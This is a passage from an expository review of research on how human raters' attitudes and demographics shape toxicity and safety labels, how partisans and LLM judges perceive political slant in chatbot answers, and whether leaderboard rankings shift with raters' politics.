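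Luettgau and colleagues say that a single Bayesian model makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary, because it estimates all the effects together. This is reasonable when the effects share a distribution, since partial pooling then pulls extreme estimates towards the rest. But in *Skewed Score* each combination of grader and LLM has its own fixed prior, so the other estimates don't pull in an extreme one. A researcher who used the same model to study 20 topics could still mistake a chance result for a real effect.

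## Raters' social attitudes and their ratings of toxic and unsafe text

Researchers were studying raters' beliefs before chatbots became common, because automatic filters for online comments learn from examples that people have labelled as toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for later work. It compared raters' attitudes to matters such as race, free speech and tradition with their scores for offensive and racist language. People wrote all the posts that the raters scored, so the results apply to AI outputs only by analogy.

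### Attitudes and toxic posts

In the first of two studies, 641 Americans each rated the same 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing that didn't refer to any group, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. Participants rated how offensive and how racist each post was, then answered questions about seven attitudes and their politics. The table gives the correlations with participants' average ratings, with a dash where Sap and colleagues found no significant correlation.

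| Attitude | Anti-Black posts: offensive | Anti-Black posts: racist | African American English: racist | Swearing: offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
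| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |

Raters who endorsed racist beliefs gave the anti-Black posts much lower ratings. The correlation between endorsing these beliefs and the average racism rating a rater gave those posts was −0.57, so this one scale accounts for about a third of the variation in those ratings (0.57² ≈ 0.33). Raters who endorsed racist beliefs were also slightly more likely to call the posts in African American English racist, but the scale accounts for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings. None of the attitudes significantly predicted how offensive raters found the posts in African American English.

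Traditionalists were less offended than other raters by the anti-Black posts but more offended by the swearing, and conservatives showed the same pattern, so leniency can't explain these results.

It is harder to say which attitude is responsible, because racist beliefs correlated at 0.70 with conservative politics and at −0.71 with the belief that hate speech does harm, and the table treats each attitude separately. Participants also answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so someone who had just called five posts harmless may have wanted to give consistent answers. The racism scale also overlaps with the content of the posts. One item on the scale is the claim that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States, and one of the posts contains the claim that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". A rater who agrees with the first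 will probably not object much to the second. That is close to favouring an answer because it fits one's beliefs, but the overlap also makes a high correlation less surprising.

The second study was more like ordinary labelling work. Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters for each post. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, though the associations looked weaker. Weaker associations would be expected from this design, because a single rating is noisier than an average over five posts, and Sap and colleagues had cut each attitude scale to one question.

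The evidence about African American English was somewhat stronger in this study. Conservative raters found these posts both more offensive and more racist, but this time some of the posts also contained swearing or slurs. The association with politics was largest for posts containing a racial slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how they rated African American English in either study, which Sap and colleagues had not expected.

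Sap and colleagues also compared people's ratings with those of Perspective, a widely used commercial tool that scores text for toxicity. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). It could also reflect how much each group's ratings varied, rather than whether Perspective shares the first group's standards. If the second group rated nearly every anti-Black post as very racist, their ratings would vary little and would correlate weakly with any other scores.

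### Who calls a chatbot's reply unsafe

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected ratings of AI outputs on a much larger scale. Raters judged a chatbot's last reply in conversations of up to five turns, in which people had tried to provoke it into saying something unsafe. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings, from raters in the United States and India. The other has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 American raters. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per conversation.

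The dataset records raters' race, gender and age but not their beliefs. Aroyo and colleagues use these demographics as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly.

In one conversation, the user suggests looking for the lynching tree, and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. This conversation was chosen as an illustration, so it is weak evidence about the other 1,339, even though a reason for the gap is easy to think of.

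*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed the whole dataset with Bayesian multilevel models. After exclusions, there were 252 raters and about 101,000 judgements. Age had the clearest effect, with younger raters more likely to call a reply unsafe. However, 67% of the oldest group called the lynching conversation unsafe, compared with 55% of Gen Z. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but the two interacted. East Asian women flagged fewer conversations than East Asian men, while white and South Asian women flagged more than the men in their groups.

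The model estimates how far ratings from each combination of race and gender depart from what race and gender would predict separately. Homan and colleagues describe the effects for East Asian and South Asian women as strong, but the 95% interval excludes zero only for East Asian women. They also report that Indigenous raters responded most to how harmful a conversation was. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for white raters. This result needs replication because there were only ten Indigenous raters, from communities as different as Alaska Native and Pacific Islander.

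The models also have no term for country, although 93 of the 173 people recruited to rate the 990 conversations were in India. A difference between South Asian and white raters may therefore be partly a difference between people living in India and people living in the United States.

The dataset's labelling rule also magnifies small differences in how readily raters answer "yes". Raters answered 16 or 24 questions about each reply, covering harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. Suppose one rater wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of questions and another to 2%, and that errors on different questions are independent. With 16 questions, the first will label 15% of safe replies unsafe and the second 28%. Homan and colleagues analysed only this overall rating, so a group that looks more sensitive to harm might just be slightly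 more inclined to answer "yes".

### How well identity predicts belief

Demographics can be a poor substitute for information about raters' beliefs, which developers often lack. They often know a rater's age and gender but rarely her views on free speech. In Sap and colleagues' data, race correlated at −0.19 with racist beliefs and had no significant correlation with the belief that hate speech does harm. Black raters found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5). Given the mix of raters in the sample, that gap accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in average offensiveness ratings, while racist beliefs account for 26%. Political affiliation was a better substitute than race, but it is itself close to a belief.

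Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested the effect of raters' identity more directly. They recruited a pool of African American raters, a pool of LGBTQ raters and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool rated the toxicity of each of 25,500 news comments from one online platform. Goyal and colleagues chose two thirds of the comments because they mentioned one of the two groups.

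The average differences between pools were small. The odds that the control pool would call a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.99 times those of the African American pool, and only the first difference was significant. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool. Even the significant results are somewhat uncertain, because Goyal and colleagues entered the ID numbers of raters and comments as ordinary covariates and fitted no random effects. With 382,500 ratings, this choice probably makes the intervals too narrow.

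For about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating from an identity pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These differences went in both directions, so they could cancel out in an overall average. Of the comments with these differences, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly. Goyal and colleagues conclude that raters from the relevant groups are critical for judging such comments.

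But each average comes from only five ratings, so if individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two pools with identical views will differ by a point or more on about 11% of comments by chance. Most comments probably get more consistent ratings than that, so chance may not explain all the disagreement between the pools. Still, comments about identity may be the ones people disagree about most, whichever pool they are in. Randomly splitting the control pool in half and comparing the halves would show how much disagreement to expect without any difference in identity.

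*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a third dataset, which contains 13,036 offensiveness ratings from 262 people. Black raters scored comments about 0.29 points higher than white raters did, after controlling for the comment. Women's ratings did not differ significantly from men's. Overall agreement among raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29.

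Demographics explained little of the disagreement between individual raters in Homan and colleagues' models. The standard deviation between raters on the model's underlying scale was 0.85 without demographics, 0.90 with race, gender, age and education, and 0.81 when race could also interact with the other three (the published figures are exponentiated, so these are their logarithms). The variance between raters was therefore about 8% lower in the last model than in the first, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true reduction could be zero. Homan and colleagues also report that the predictors in the simpler demographic model explain 28% of the variance in ratings. Those predictors include the phase of data collection, and the conversations in the last phase were different and more often unsafe, so the 28% does not measure the effect of demographics alone.

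The ecological fallacy is treating a group average as a fact about each member, and *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) applies the term to raters. Predicting a rater's judgements from their demographic group involves two weak steps, from identity to belief and from belief to rating. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) examined the first step with a moral foundations questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to moral concerns such as fairness, loyalty and purity. It reports no significant relationship between raters' demographic traits and their moral profiles. This does not prove that no relationship exists, but it gives developers little reason to assume a strong one.

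### What attitude questions add

If demographics are a poor guide to raters' beliefs, asking raters about their views should help predict their ratings. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), a model that predicted individual raters' scores from the text alone was off by 0.88 points on average. Adding demographics reduced the error to 0.79, and also adding survey answers reduced it to 0.69. The survey answers therefore contained information that the demographics did not, though most of the error remained.

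*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measured a much wider range of values. Li and colleagues asked 100 Americans to rate 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm) and to complete questionnaires on life values, moral foundations, empathy and familiarity with AI. The raters judged requests that a user might send to an AI system, not the system's outputs. Li and colleagues chose prompts so that the results would not depend on any one model's replies, and because safety filters usually check prompts.

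Raters' traits, including their demographics and values, explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings. Including interactions between traits raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27.3%.

The 2.3% from Li and colleagues isn't directly comparable with the 33% from Sap and colleagues because the two percentages have different denominators. Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over five similar posts, so all the remaining variation was between people. Li and colleagues tried to explain individual ratings, which vary mostly because the prompts differ. Their model also has no trait-by-prompt interactions, so it can detect only whether raters with a given trait are more or less lenient overall.

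Li and colleagues looked for interactions between traits and prompts, and found many small ones. For example, raters who leaned towards authority over universal concern for others reacted more strongly to sexual content and less strongly to harm to children. The effects may be small partly because Li and colleagues compressed 21 psychological measures into three factors, which they describe as only weakly interpretable. Sap and colleagues asked raters about race and found that their answers were strongly associated with their ratings of racist text. A broad measure of someone's values may predict their ratings much less well than a question about the subject of the text.

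Whether liberals or conservatives give higher ratings also depends on the content. Liberals gave lower harm ratings than conservatives in *PluriHarms*, but higher ratings to anti-Black posts in Sap and colleagues' first study. Neither result shows that one side is generally more sensitive to harm.

Raters disagree in partly consistent ways, even where the questionnaires fail to explain their differences. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points out of 100, compared with 25 when it was given the group's average ratings. The error was 23 when it was given a summary of the person's values that it had inferred from the same 100 ratings. If the disagreement were all random, a person's earlier ratings would not have improved the predictions.

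Researchers have also looked for moral views in raters' comments. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people judged the safety of AI-generated images and could add comments, which an automatic classifier labelled for moral concerns such as care, authority and purity. The study does deal with AI outputs, but the comments show the reasons people chose to give for a rating. A rater who objected to an image and called it indecent did not necessarily hold a stronger belief in purity beforehand.

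### Bias to remove or perspectives to represent

Researchers disagree about what to do with these differences. Some consider them bias, because they think there is a correct label and some raters miss it for reasons unrelated to the text. Someone who calls a harmless post racist because of its dialect has made a mistake, whatever their values. These researchers would retrain such raters, adjust for their leanings or defer to experts, then report one safety score with a margin of error.

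The other view is that what counts as unsafe depends partly on who is affected, and that averaging ratings hides this. Aroyo and colleagues avoid the word "bias" and argue that developers should not assume they need to remove differences between raters. Homan and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from a broad range of backgrounds and, where money is short, having each person rate fewer items so that more people can rate each one. A safety score would then be a distribution, or a set of scores for different groups.

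The choice of raters can reverse a label. In the lynching conversation, 36% of white raters and 70% of Black raters called the reply unsafe. If a pool were 80% white and 20% Black, we would expect 43% of raters to call it unsafe, so it would probably pass a majority vote. With equal numbers from each group, the figure would be 53%, and the reply would probably fail. People who think the reply has a correct label will see this change as an error caused by recruitment. Those who want to represent different perspectives would report both groups' percentages, but they would still have to decide whether the chatbot may give the reply. They could require a majority in every group to consider a reply safe, but this would make the system more cautious and give small groups of raters a great deal of influence.

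She also has to decide which perspectives to represent. If she groups raters by demographics, the average for Black raters won't represent the 30% of them who did not call the reply unsafe. Grouping raters by attitude would track their views more closely, but it would also give people who score high on racist beliefs a say in whether anti-Black text is racist, which few advocates of diverse rating pools want. Sap and colleagues recommend modelling the whole range of toxicity labels, yet they call high ratings for African American English an overestimate and want to shift power towards the targets of oppression. Their position is defensible, but it depends on a judgement about whose views should count, and that judgement can't be derived from the ratings.

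Deferring to experts doesn't avoid that judgement. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority label with one from trust and safety specialists, and the two differed for 34% of the 350 conversations. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe. The experts work for the company and write the guidelines that raters follow, so the comparison shows how far the crowd departs from company policy, not whether the crowd is wrong about what would hurt people.

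To find careless raters, Homan and colleagues flagged people who rushed, gave the same answer repeatedly, or disagreed unusually often with everyone else. They excluded 31 of these raters after checking their responses by hand. A check for disagreement can flag attentive people with unusual views as well as people who aren't paying attention.

Much of the dispute comes from using one label for both questions of fact, such as whether a reply contains a demonstrably false theory, and questions about whether the reply offends a particular group. The overall safety rating in *DICES* combines the two, so researchers can't tell from an "unsafe" label alone whether a disagreement between raters should be corrected or kept. Because the dataset includes the separate answers, researchers could score the factual questions against a checked answer and report the others by group.

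Careful wording may not be enough to separate raters' own feelings about a post from their judgement of whether it could offend others. Sap and colleagues asked how offensive each post seemed "to you" and how offensive it could seem "to anyone". Raters with very different feelings could give the same answer to the second question, because it is about other people. But raters who were not offended by a post themselves also tended to doubt that it could offend anyone else. The two answers correlated at 0.86 overall and at 0.75 for anti-Black posts, high enough that Sap and colleagues averaged them into one score.

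## Partisans and language models rate the political slant of AI answers

People may disagree about where the political centre is. An answer halfway between the two main American parties is to the left of a committed Republican and to the right of a committed Democrat. In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people from both parties whether AI answers leaned towards either side.

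### How respondents judged slant

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty, and others covered gun control, school vouchers, tariffs and birthright citizenship. To make the questions more like real use, the researchers asked respondents what else they would ask a model and added some of their suggestions.

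Respondents saw answers from two models side by side, without the models' names. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, or 18 each. Respondents said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias, according to Grimmer in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

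The slant score averages these judgements, and a negative score means a slant towards Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17. Respondents saw a Democratic slant in its answers on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, with a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and no slant on 21. The size of the scores suggests that each judgement counts as −1, 0 or 1. If so, the share of judgements that found a Democratic slant in o3's answers was 17 percentage points higher than the share that found a Republican slant.

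The wording makes the score partly relative, because a respondent who picks one answer as the more biased may think the other is slightly biased too. A model could therefore look better if its answers happened to appear beside very slanted ones. The score also uses only 30 questions, and another 30 might have produced different results.

### What agreement between the parties establishes

Both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Harrison reports that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. These counts probably include slants that were not statistically significant, since the average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models did not differ significantly from neutral. Respondents saw the largest slant in OpenAI's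 models, about four times that of Google's. They saw the second largest in the models of Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises them as unbiased.

The difference between the parties is what one would expect if respondents' politics affected their judgements. But a belief effect can't easily explain why Democrats also saw a slant towards their own side. Suppose s is the slant that a reader with no partisan bias would see. Republicans see the answer as further left than it is, by an amount a, and Democrats see it as further right than it is, by an amount b:

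Republicans' average = s − a

Democrats' average = s + b

There are still too many unknowns to solve for s. But if the Democrats' average is −0.05, then s must be −0.05 or lower, because b can only have moved their average to the right. Under these assumptions, the Democrats' ratings can understate the leftward slant but not overstate it.

The argument fails if b is negative. Democrats might have perceived a left-wing slant because they had heard that chatbots are left-wing, and removing the models' names would not prevent that. Or respondents from both parties might treat a certain tone, such as that of a university press release, as a sign of liberal politics. In either case, both groups could be biased in the same direction.

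Even if the parties are right about the slant, their agreement does not show that the answers are wrong. Harrison describes an answer from one of Alibaba's models that argued for abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that life is always valuable. The answer did not mention victims' families or the possibility that the death penalty deters murder. Respondents called it left-leaning, which seems reasonable, but its main claim is about values and can't be checked against facts. An answer about tariffs, by contrast, could be accurate about their effect on prices and still look like an attack on the party that supports them.

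Hall accepts this limitation. In his essay *AI's Political Architecture*, he says contested political questions have no ground truth, so researchers can only compare answers with one another. He told Harrison that users may consider a factually wrong answer neutral or a correct one not neutral. He and his coauthors plan to test questions with clear factual answers, partly to see whether people perceive a "just the facts" tone as biased.

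The measured slant also depends on what graders look for. In June 2026, the *Washington Post* put more than two dozen political questions to six models, using a method based on earlier work from Stanford and Dartmouth. Journalists labelled each answer by whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both, according to *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

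Those figures are much more striking than a slant of −0.17, but they measure something different. The *Post* limited answers to 30 words, which left little room for a second side, and an answer that mentions both sides can still clearly favour one. The journalists also did not grade as Democrats and Republicans, so the results can't be used to tell whether people from different parties would have given the same labels.

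### Congenial answers and neutral answers

Hall's essay reports a later round of the survey, which covered major models released by late summer 2025. This time respondents judged xAI's Grok the most left-leaning. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and independents did in all five models compared, but Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in three of them.

Respondents also rated the quality of the answers. Republicans and Democrats each gave answers slanted towards their own party higher ratings than members of the other party did, as expected if beliefs affect judgements. However, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers judged to have no slant.

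Hall concludes that Americans on the whole want neutral answers to contested questions, not a model that flatters their politics. The data fit that conclusion, but if the same people rated both slant and quality, their opinion of an answer's quality may have affected how biased they thought it was. Someone who finds an answer badly argued may call it biased because she dislikes it, and someone who finds it sensible may call it neutral. Answers seen as neutral would then get higher quality ratings even if neutrality itself made no difference.

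An experiment by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall provides better evidence, because they changed the answers by instructing the models to be neutral. The Polarization Research Lab reports that this significantly reduced the perceived left-leaning slant, particularly among Republicans, and made respondents more satisfied with the answers. The larger effect among Republicans is unsurprising, since they had perceived more slant to begin with.

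Harrison adds that respondents thought the neutral answers were of higher quality, trusted them more and were more likely to consider using the model. Republicans' interest in using the models rose only modestly, and people who say they would use a model more may not do so.

The new answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Google's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides and said that the states remained divided. That changed the content, but a model could also make an answer look neutral by adding cautious phrases to the same one-sided argument. Respondents' ratings of slant alone would not distinguish between these two kinds of change.

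Hedging can also make an answer worse. Hall gives the example of a user who asked Gemini in February 2024 whether Hitler or Elon Musk's meme tweets had harmed society more. Gemini replied that both were bad and that people should decide for themselves. Training a model only to reduce perceived slant could produce more answers like that one.

### LLMs as stand-ins for partisan readers

Surveying thousands of people for every new model is expensive, so developers would like to use LLM judges instead. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that LLMs were poor at predicting whether a person would perceive another LLM's answer as biased. Grimmer told Fox Business that models could write more neutral answers when asked, but could not assess bias as the respondents did. Hall's essay reports that LLM grades often differ from people's.

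The lack of a true slant score does not weaken this finding, because the researchers could check the models' predictions against what people had said. But without such a score, the finding shows only how well the models predict people's reactions. A model that does this poorly may still be good at another task, such as counting the arguments on each side. The models were also from 2025, so newer ones may predict better.

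Hall suggests that companies could regularly survey small groups of users and train models on their responses. Such a model would need to predict the reactions of Democrats and Republicans separately. If it learned only the average reaction, it would predict the same slant for an answer that everyone considers mildly left-leaning and for one that Republicans find outrageous and Democrats find fair.

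### Three judges and one balanced text

Researchers who use LLM judges for political content often worry that the judges lean left or right. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) tried to address this by choosing judges with different leanings. Their benchmark puts eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over forming a union at work, and presses them to take a position. The judges then score each response on ten traits, five liberal and five conservative. A weighted formula combines these into one score from −100 (fully right-leaning) to 100 (fully left-leaning).

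Khetan and Khetan used three language models as judges and averaged their scores. They chose Grok-4.1 as the rightmost, GPT-4.1-mini as the leftmost and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as relatively centrist, based on their own early experiments, which they acknowledge are not an independent standard. Claude was also one of the models being tested.

A panel of models that is politically balanced in role-play may still be unbalanced when it grades, because a model's political positions can change from one task to another. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) found that models agreed most with left-wing parties on a Swiss political questionnaire. When he gave them official booklets about 48 real referenda and asked them to vote, most agreed more with centrist and centre-right parties. Their positions on the questionnaire did not predict their votes (the correlation was −0.25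 across eight models, far from significant).

The three PoliticsBench judges agreed closely. Their weighted Cohen's kappa values were between 0.84 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. This measure corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Khetan and Khetan took the results to suggest that no single judge dominated the scores.

They also gave the judges three control texts. A clearly left-leaning text scored 50.1 on average and a clearly right-leaning one −62.3, so the judges could tell them apart. But a balanced text, which should have scored near zero, scored 15.5, and all the judges placed it too far to the left. They agreed more closely on this text than on the other two, with a standard deviation of 1.59, compared with 7.76 for the left-leaning text and 10.57 for the right-leaning one.

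In the benchmark's main result, seven of the eight models had average scores between 24.8 and 38.6, and Grok had −7.8. If the judges place every text 15.5 points too far to the left, the seven models should score between about 9 and 23, and Grok about −23. The seven would still lean left, but by much less. One balanced text is too little evidence for an exact correction, and the error may vary between texts.

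The leftward tilt may come from the scoring scheme rather than the judges' politics. The ten traits include moral certainty, which seems to count as conservative, and nuanced pragmatism, which seems to count as liberal. A text that weighs both sides will almost inevitably show more nuance than certainty, so a fair judge who followed the instructions would score it as left-leaning. Adding more judges from across the political spectrum would not correct this.

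Other evidence suggests a similar tilt when language models classify the politics of news articles. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models frequently labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

Researchers can't infer the direction of a model judge's errors from its answers to political questions, whatever training produced those answers. In the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Democrats saw less left-wing slant than Republicans did, so we would expect a person on the left to understate left-wing slant. A model that gives left-leaning answers but rates a neutral article as left-leaning is, on this one point, more like a Republican respondent.

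### Why agreement can hide a shared bias

Kappa can't detect an error that all the judges share, and an error of this kind can even raise kappa if it varies from text to text. Suppose that true slant varies across texts with variance V, that the judges share an error with variance S, and that each judge also makes independent errors with variance E. If the judges have the same average score and the errors are unrelated to the true slant, their weighted kappa is about:

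(V + S) / (V + S + E)

With V = 40, E = 10 and no shared error, kappa is 0.80. If the judges also share an error with S = 40, perhaps because they all mistake academic vocabulary for a liberal slant, kappa rises to 0.89. The judges would agree more but measure slant less accurately. LLM judges might easily share such errors, since developers train them on much of the same text.

### Checking a judge by hiding the countries

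Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, checked their LLM judge more thoroughly. They study whether models treat countries equally in hypothetical international conflicts. A model gets a scenario in which, for example, Russia attacks Ukraine, and then the same scenario with the countries swapped. The task might be to classify the attack under international law or to defend one of the countries. Claude Opus 4.5 compares the two answers on five dimensions, such as loaded language and the assignment of responsibility, and scores the inconsistency on each from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 15.

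Two long answers always differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues also used pairs of fictional countries and pairs without recent conflicts as controls. All seven models tested scored 0.50 to 2.11 points higher on pairs of countries in conflict or political tension than on the controls. The researchers chose Claude as the judge partly because none of the seven came from Anthropic, so it never graded another Claude model. Claude judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time.

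As a first check, GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, scored all the answers again. It was harsher than Claude by 1.52 to 2.17 points, depending on which model it was scoring, but it ranked the seven models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). The two judges' scores also led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. The results are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how biased any one of them is.

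This check has the same weakness as the PoliticsBench panel, because two judges from different developers may still share a bias about a well-known war. Abboud and colleagues therefore masked the countries' names in a subset of the prompts and answers and had both judges score them again. If a judge treats harsh language as justified because it is about Russia, its scores should change when the name is masked. Masking can reveal such a bias even when every judge on a panel shares it.

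Masking the countries' names barely changed Claude's scores. The agreement between its masked and unmasked scores was 0.97, compared with 0.99 when it graded the unmasked answers again. Masking lowered the scores for real countries in conflict or tension by 0.20 points more than it lowered those for fictional ones. That difference is less than a tenth of the largest gap between a model's main and control scores, but two fifths of the smallest, so knowing the names can explain little of the strongest results but might explain a fair part of the weakest.

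The judges may also have recognised some unnamed countries from mentions of a treaty or a past war. If so, the masked scores would still contain some of the bias that masking was meant to remove.

Two people graded 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores. Abboud and colleagues chose half the pairs at random and half because they produced the most disagreement.

| Agreement (weighted kappa) | All 50 pairs | Random half |
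|---|---|---|
| Between the two people | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude with the people | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.7 with the people | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Claude came fairly close to human agreement on ordinary pairs but did much worse on difficult ones. Two people are also too few to represent the range of opinion about conflicts such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

PoliticsBench could not use masking in the same way, because its judges grade the political content that masking would hide. Researchers could instead test the judges with pairs of texts that make equally strong arguments for opposite sides, and check whether the two scores are equally far from zero.

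### When companies grade their own models

OpenAI published an evaluation of political bias in its models in October 2025, and Anthropic followed in November. Hall writes that each company assembled a set of political prompts, collected its models' answers and had an LLM grade them. OpenAI distinguishes five kinds of bias. Anthropic aims for even-handedness, which it tests with matched prompts from opposing sides, and it released its code so that others can run the test.

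Both companies used their own models as graders. Hall thinks the evaluations are serious work, but objects that a politically biased model may be unable to detect its own bias. He also points to his survey's finding that LLM grades differ from people's, and argues that the public won't trust companies that grade themselves.

Matched prompts partly address the objection about bias, because a grader's leniency cancels out when it compares how a model helps with a conservative essay and with a liberal one. But a grader that shares the model's blind spots might accept a weak conservative essay because it doesn't know what a strong one would contain. A conservative reader would be more likely to notice the weakness.

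To check a grader properly, a company would have Democrats and Republicans grade a sample of the answers it graded, then compare the grader with each party separately, because 80% agreement overall could mean 90% with one party and 70% with the other. Hall notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document published with the model, reports on even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals. He suggests that companies add ratings from users and independent organisations to such documents.

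Independent researchers often rely on the same companies' models. A Princeton group used one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model as judges for the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. The judges rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to 3 (favours Republicans) and were not told whether ChatGPT had used its memory of the user.

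With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. A constant political bias in the judges would not affect this comparison, but a judge that was worse at recognising right-wing slant could have missed some of the movement in Republicans' answers. The results are preliminary and the effect is small, but they suggest that a ChatGPT user with memory on may get answers that already lean slightly towards her own side, whereas Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey respondents graded the models' default answers.

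## Do model rankings change with the raters' politics?

Voters on most leaderboards choose which of two models gave the better answers, not which is more politically slanted, and their conversations with the models usually have nothing to do with politics. If Republicans and Democrats disagree about the quality of answers as well as their slant, a model's rank depends on who votes.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) tested whether model rankings change with the raters' politics in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, using a framework called HUMAINE. All three work for Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* also promotes the HUMAINE leaderboard to AI labs. A finding that developers need carefully recruited raters is good for Prolific's business, but the company has released the data, so other researchers can check the results.

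### How HUMAINE collects votes

HUMAINE's 23,404 participants came from 22 groups (strata) in the United States and the United Kingdom. Six groups were defined by age, eight by ethnicity and eight by politics. The American political groups were Democrats, Republicans and independents. The British ones were supporters of the Conservatives, Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and Reform UK.

Each participant chose a topic and talked to two anonymous models side by side. Every message went to both models, and participants had to complete at least three turns before voting. They then picked the better model, or called a tie, on each of four aspects of the conversation, such as communication style, and chose an overall winner.

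The data cover 28 models and 119,890 judgements. Each comparison produced five judgements, so there were about 24,000 comparisons, barely more than the number of participants. Few people can therefore have voted many times, so repeated ratings by the same person matter much less here than in most rating studies.

Within each group, an algorithm mostly paired models of similar strength, because a vote between a very good model and a very bad one provides little information. Strong models therefore mostly faced strong opponents, which made raw win rates misleading, so Petrova and colleagues needed a statistical model that accounts for the opponent.

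### The Bradley–Terry–Davidson model

The Bradley–Terry–Davidson model predicts a win, a loss or a tie from the difference between two AI models' strengths, θ. Petrova and colleagues add adjustments for the rater's demographic groups:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

Z = e^η + e^−η + ν

Here η is A's advantage over B with a particular rater, and ν reflects how readily people call a tie. The term u_A is the sum of three adjustments to A's strength, one each for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the sum on about the same scale as a single adjustment.

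Suppose models A and B are equally strong and raters call a tie 10% of the time. Then ν is 0.22, and each model wins 45% of the time. Now suppose Republicans have an adjustment of +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, and the other adjustments are zero. For a Republican rater, η is 0.2 / √3 = 0.12. Among Republican raters, A wins 50% of the time and B wins 40%. If Democrats have the opposite adjustments instead of zero, the two parties will rank A and B in opposite orders.

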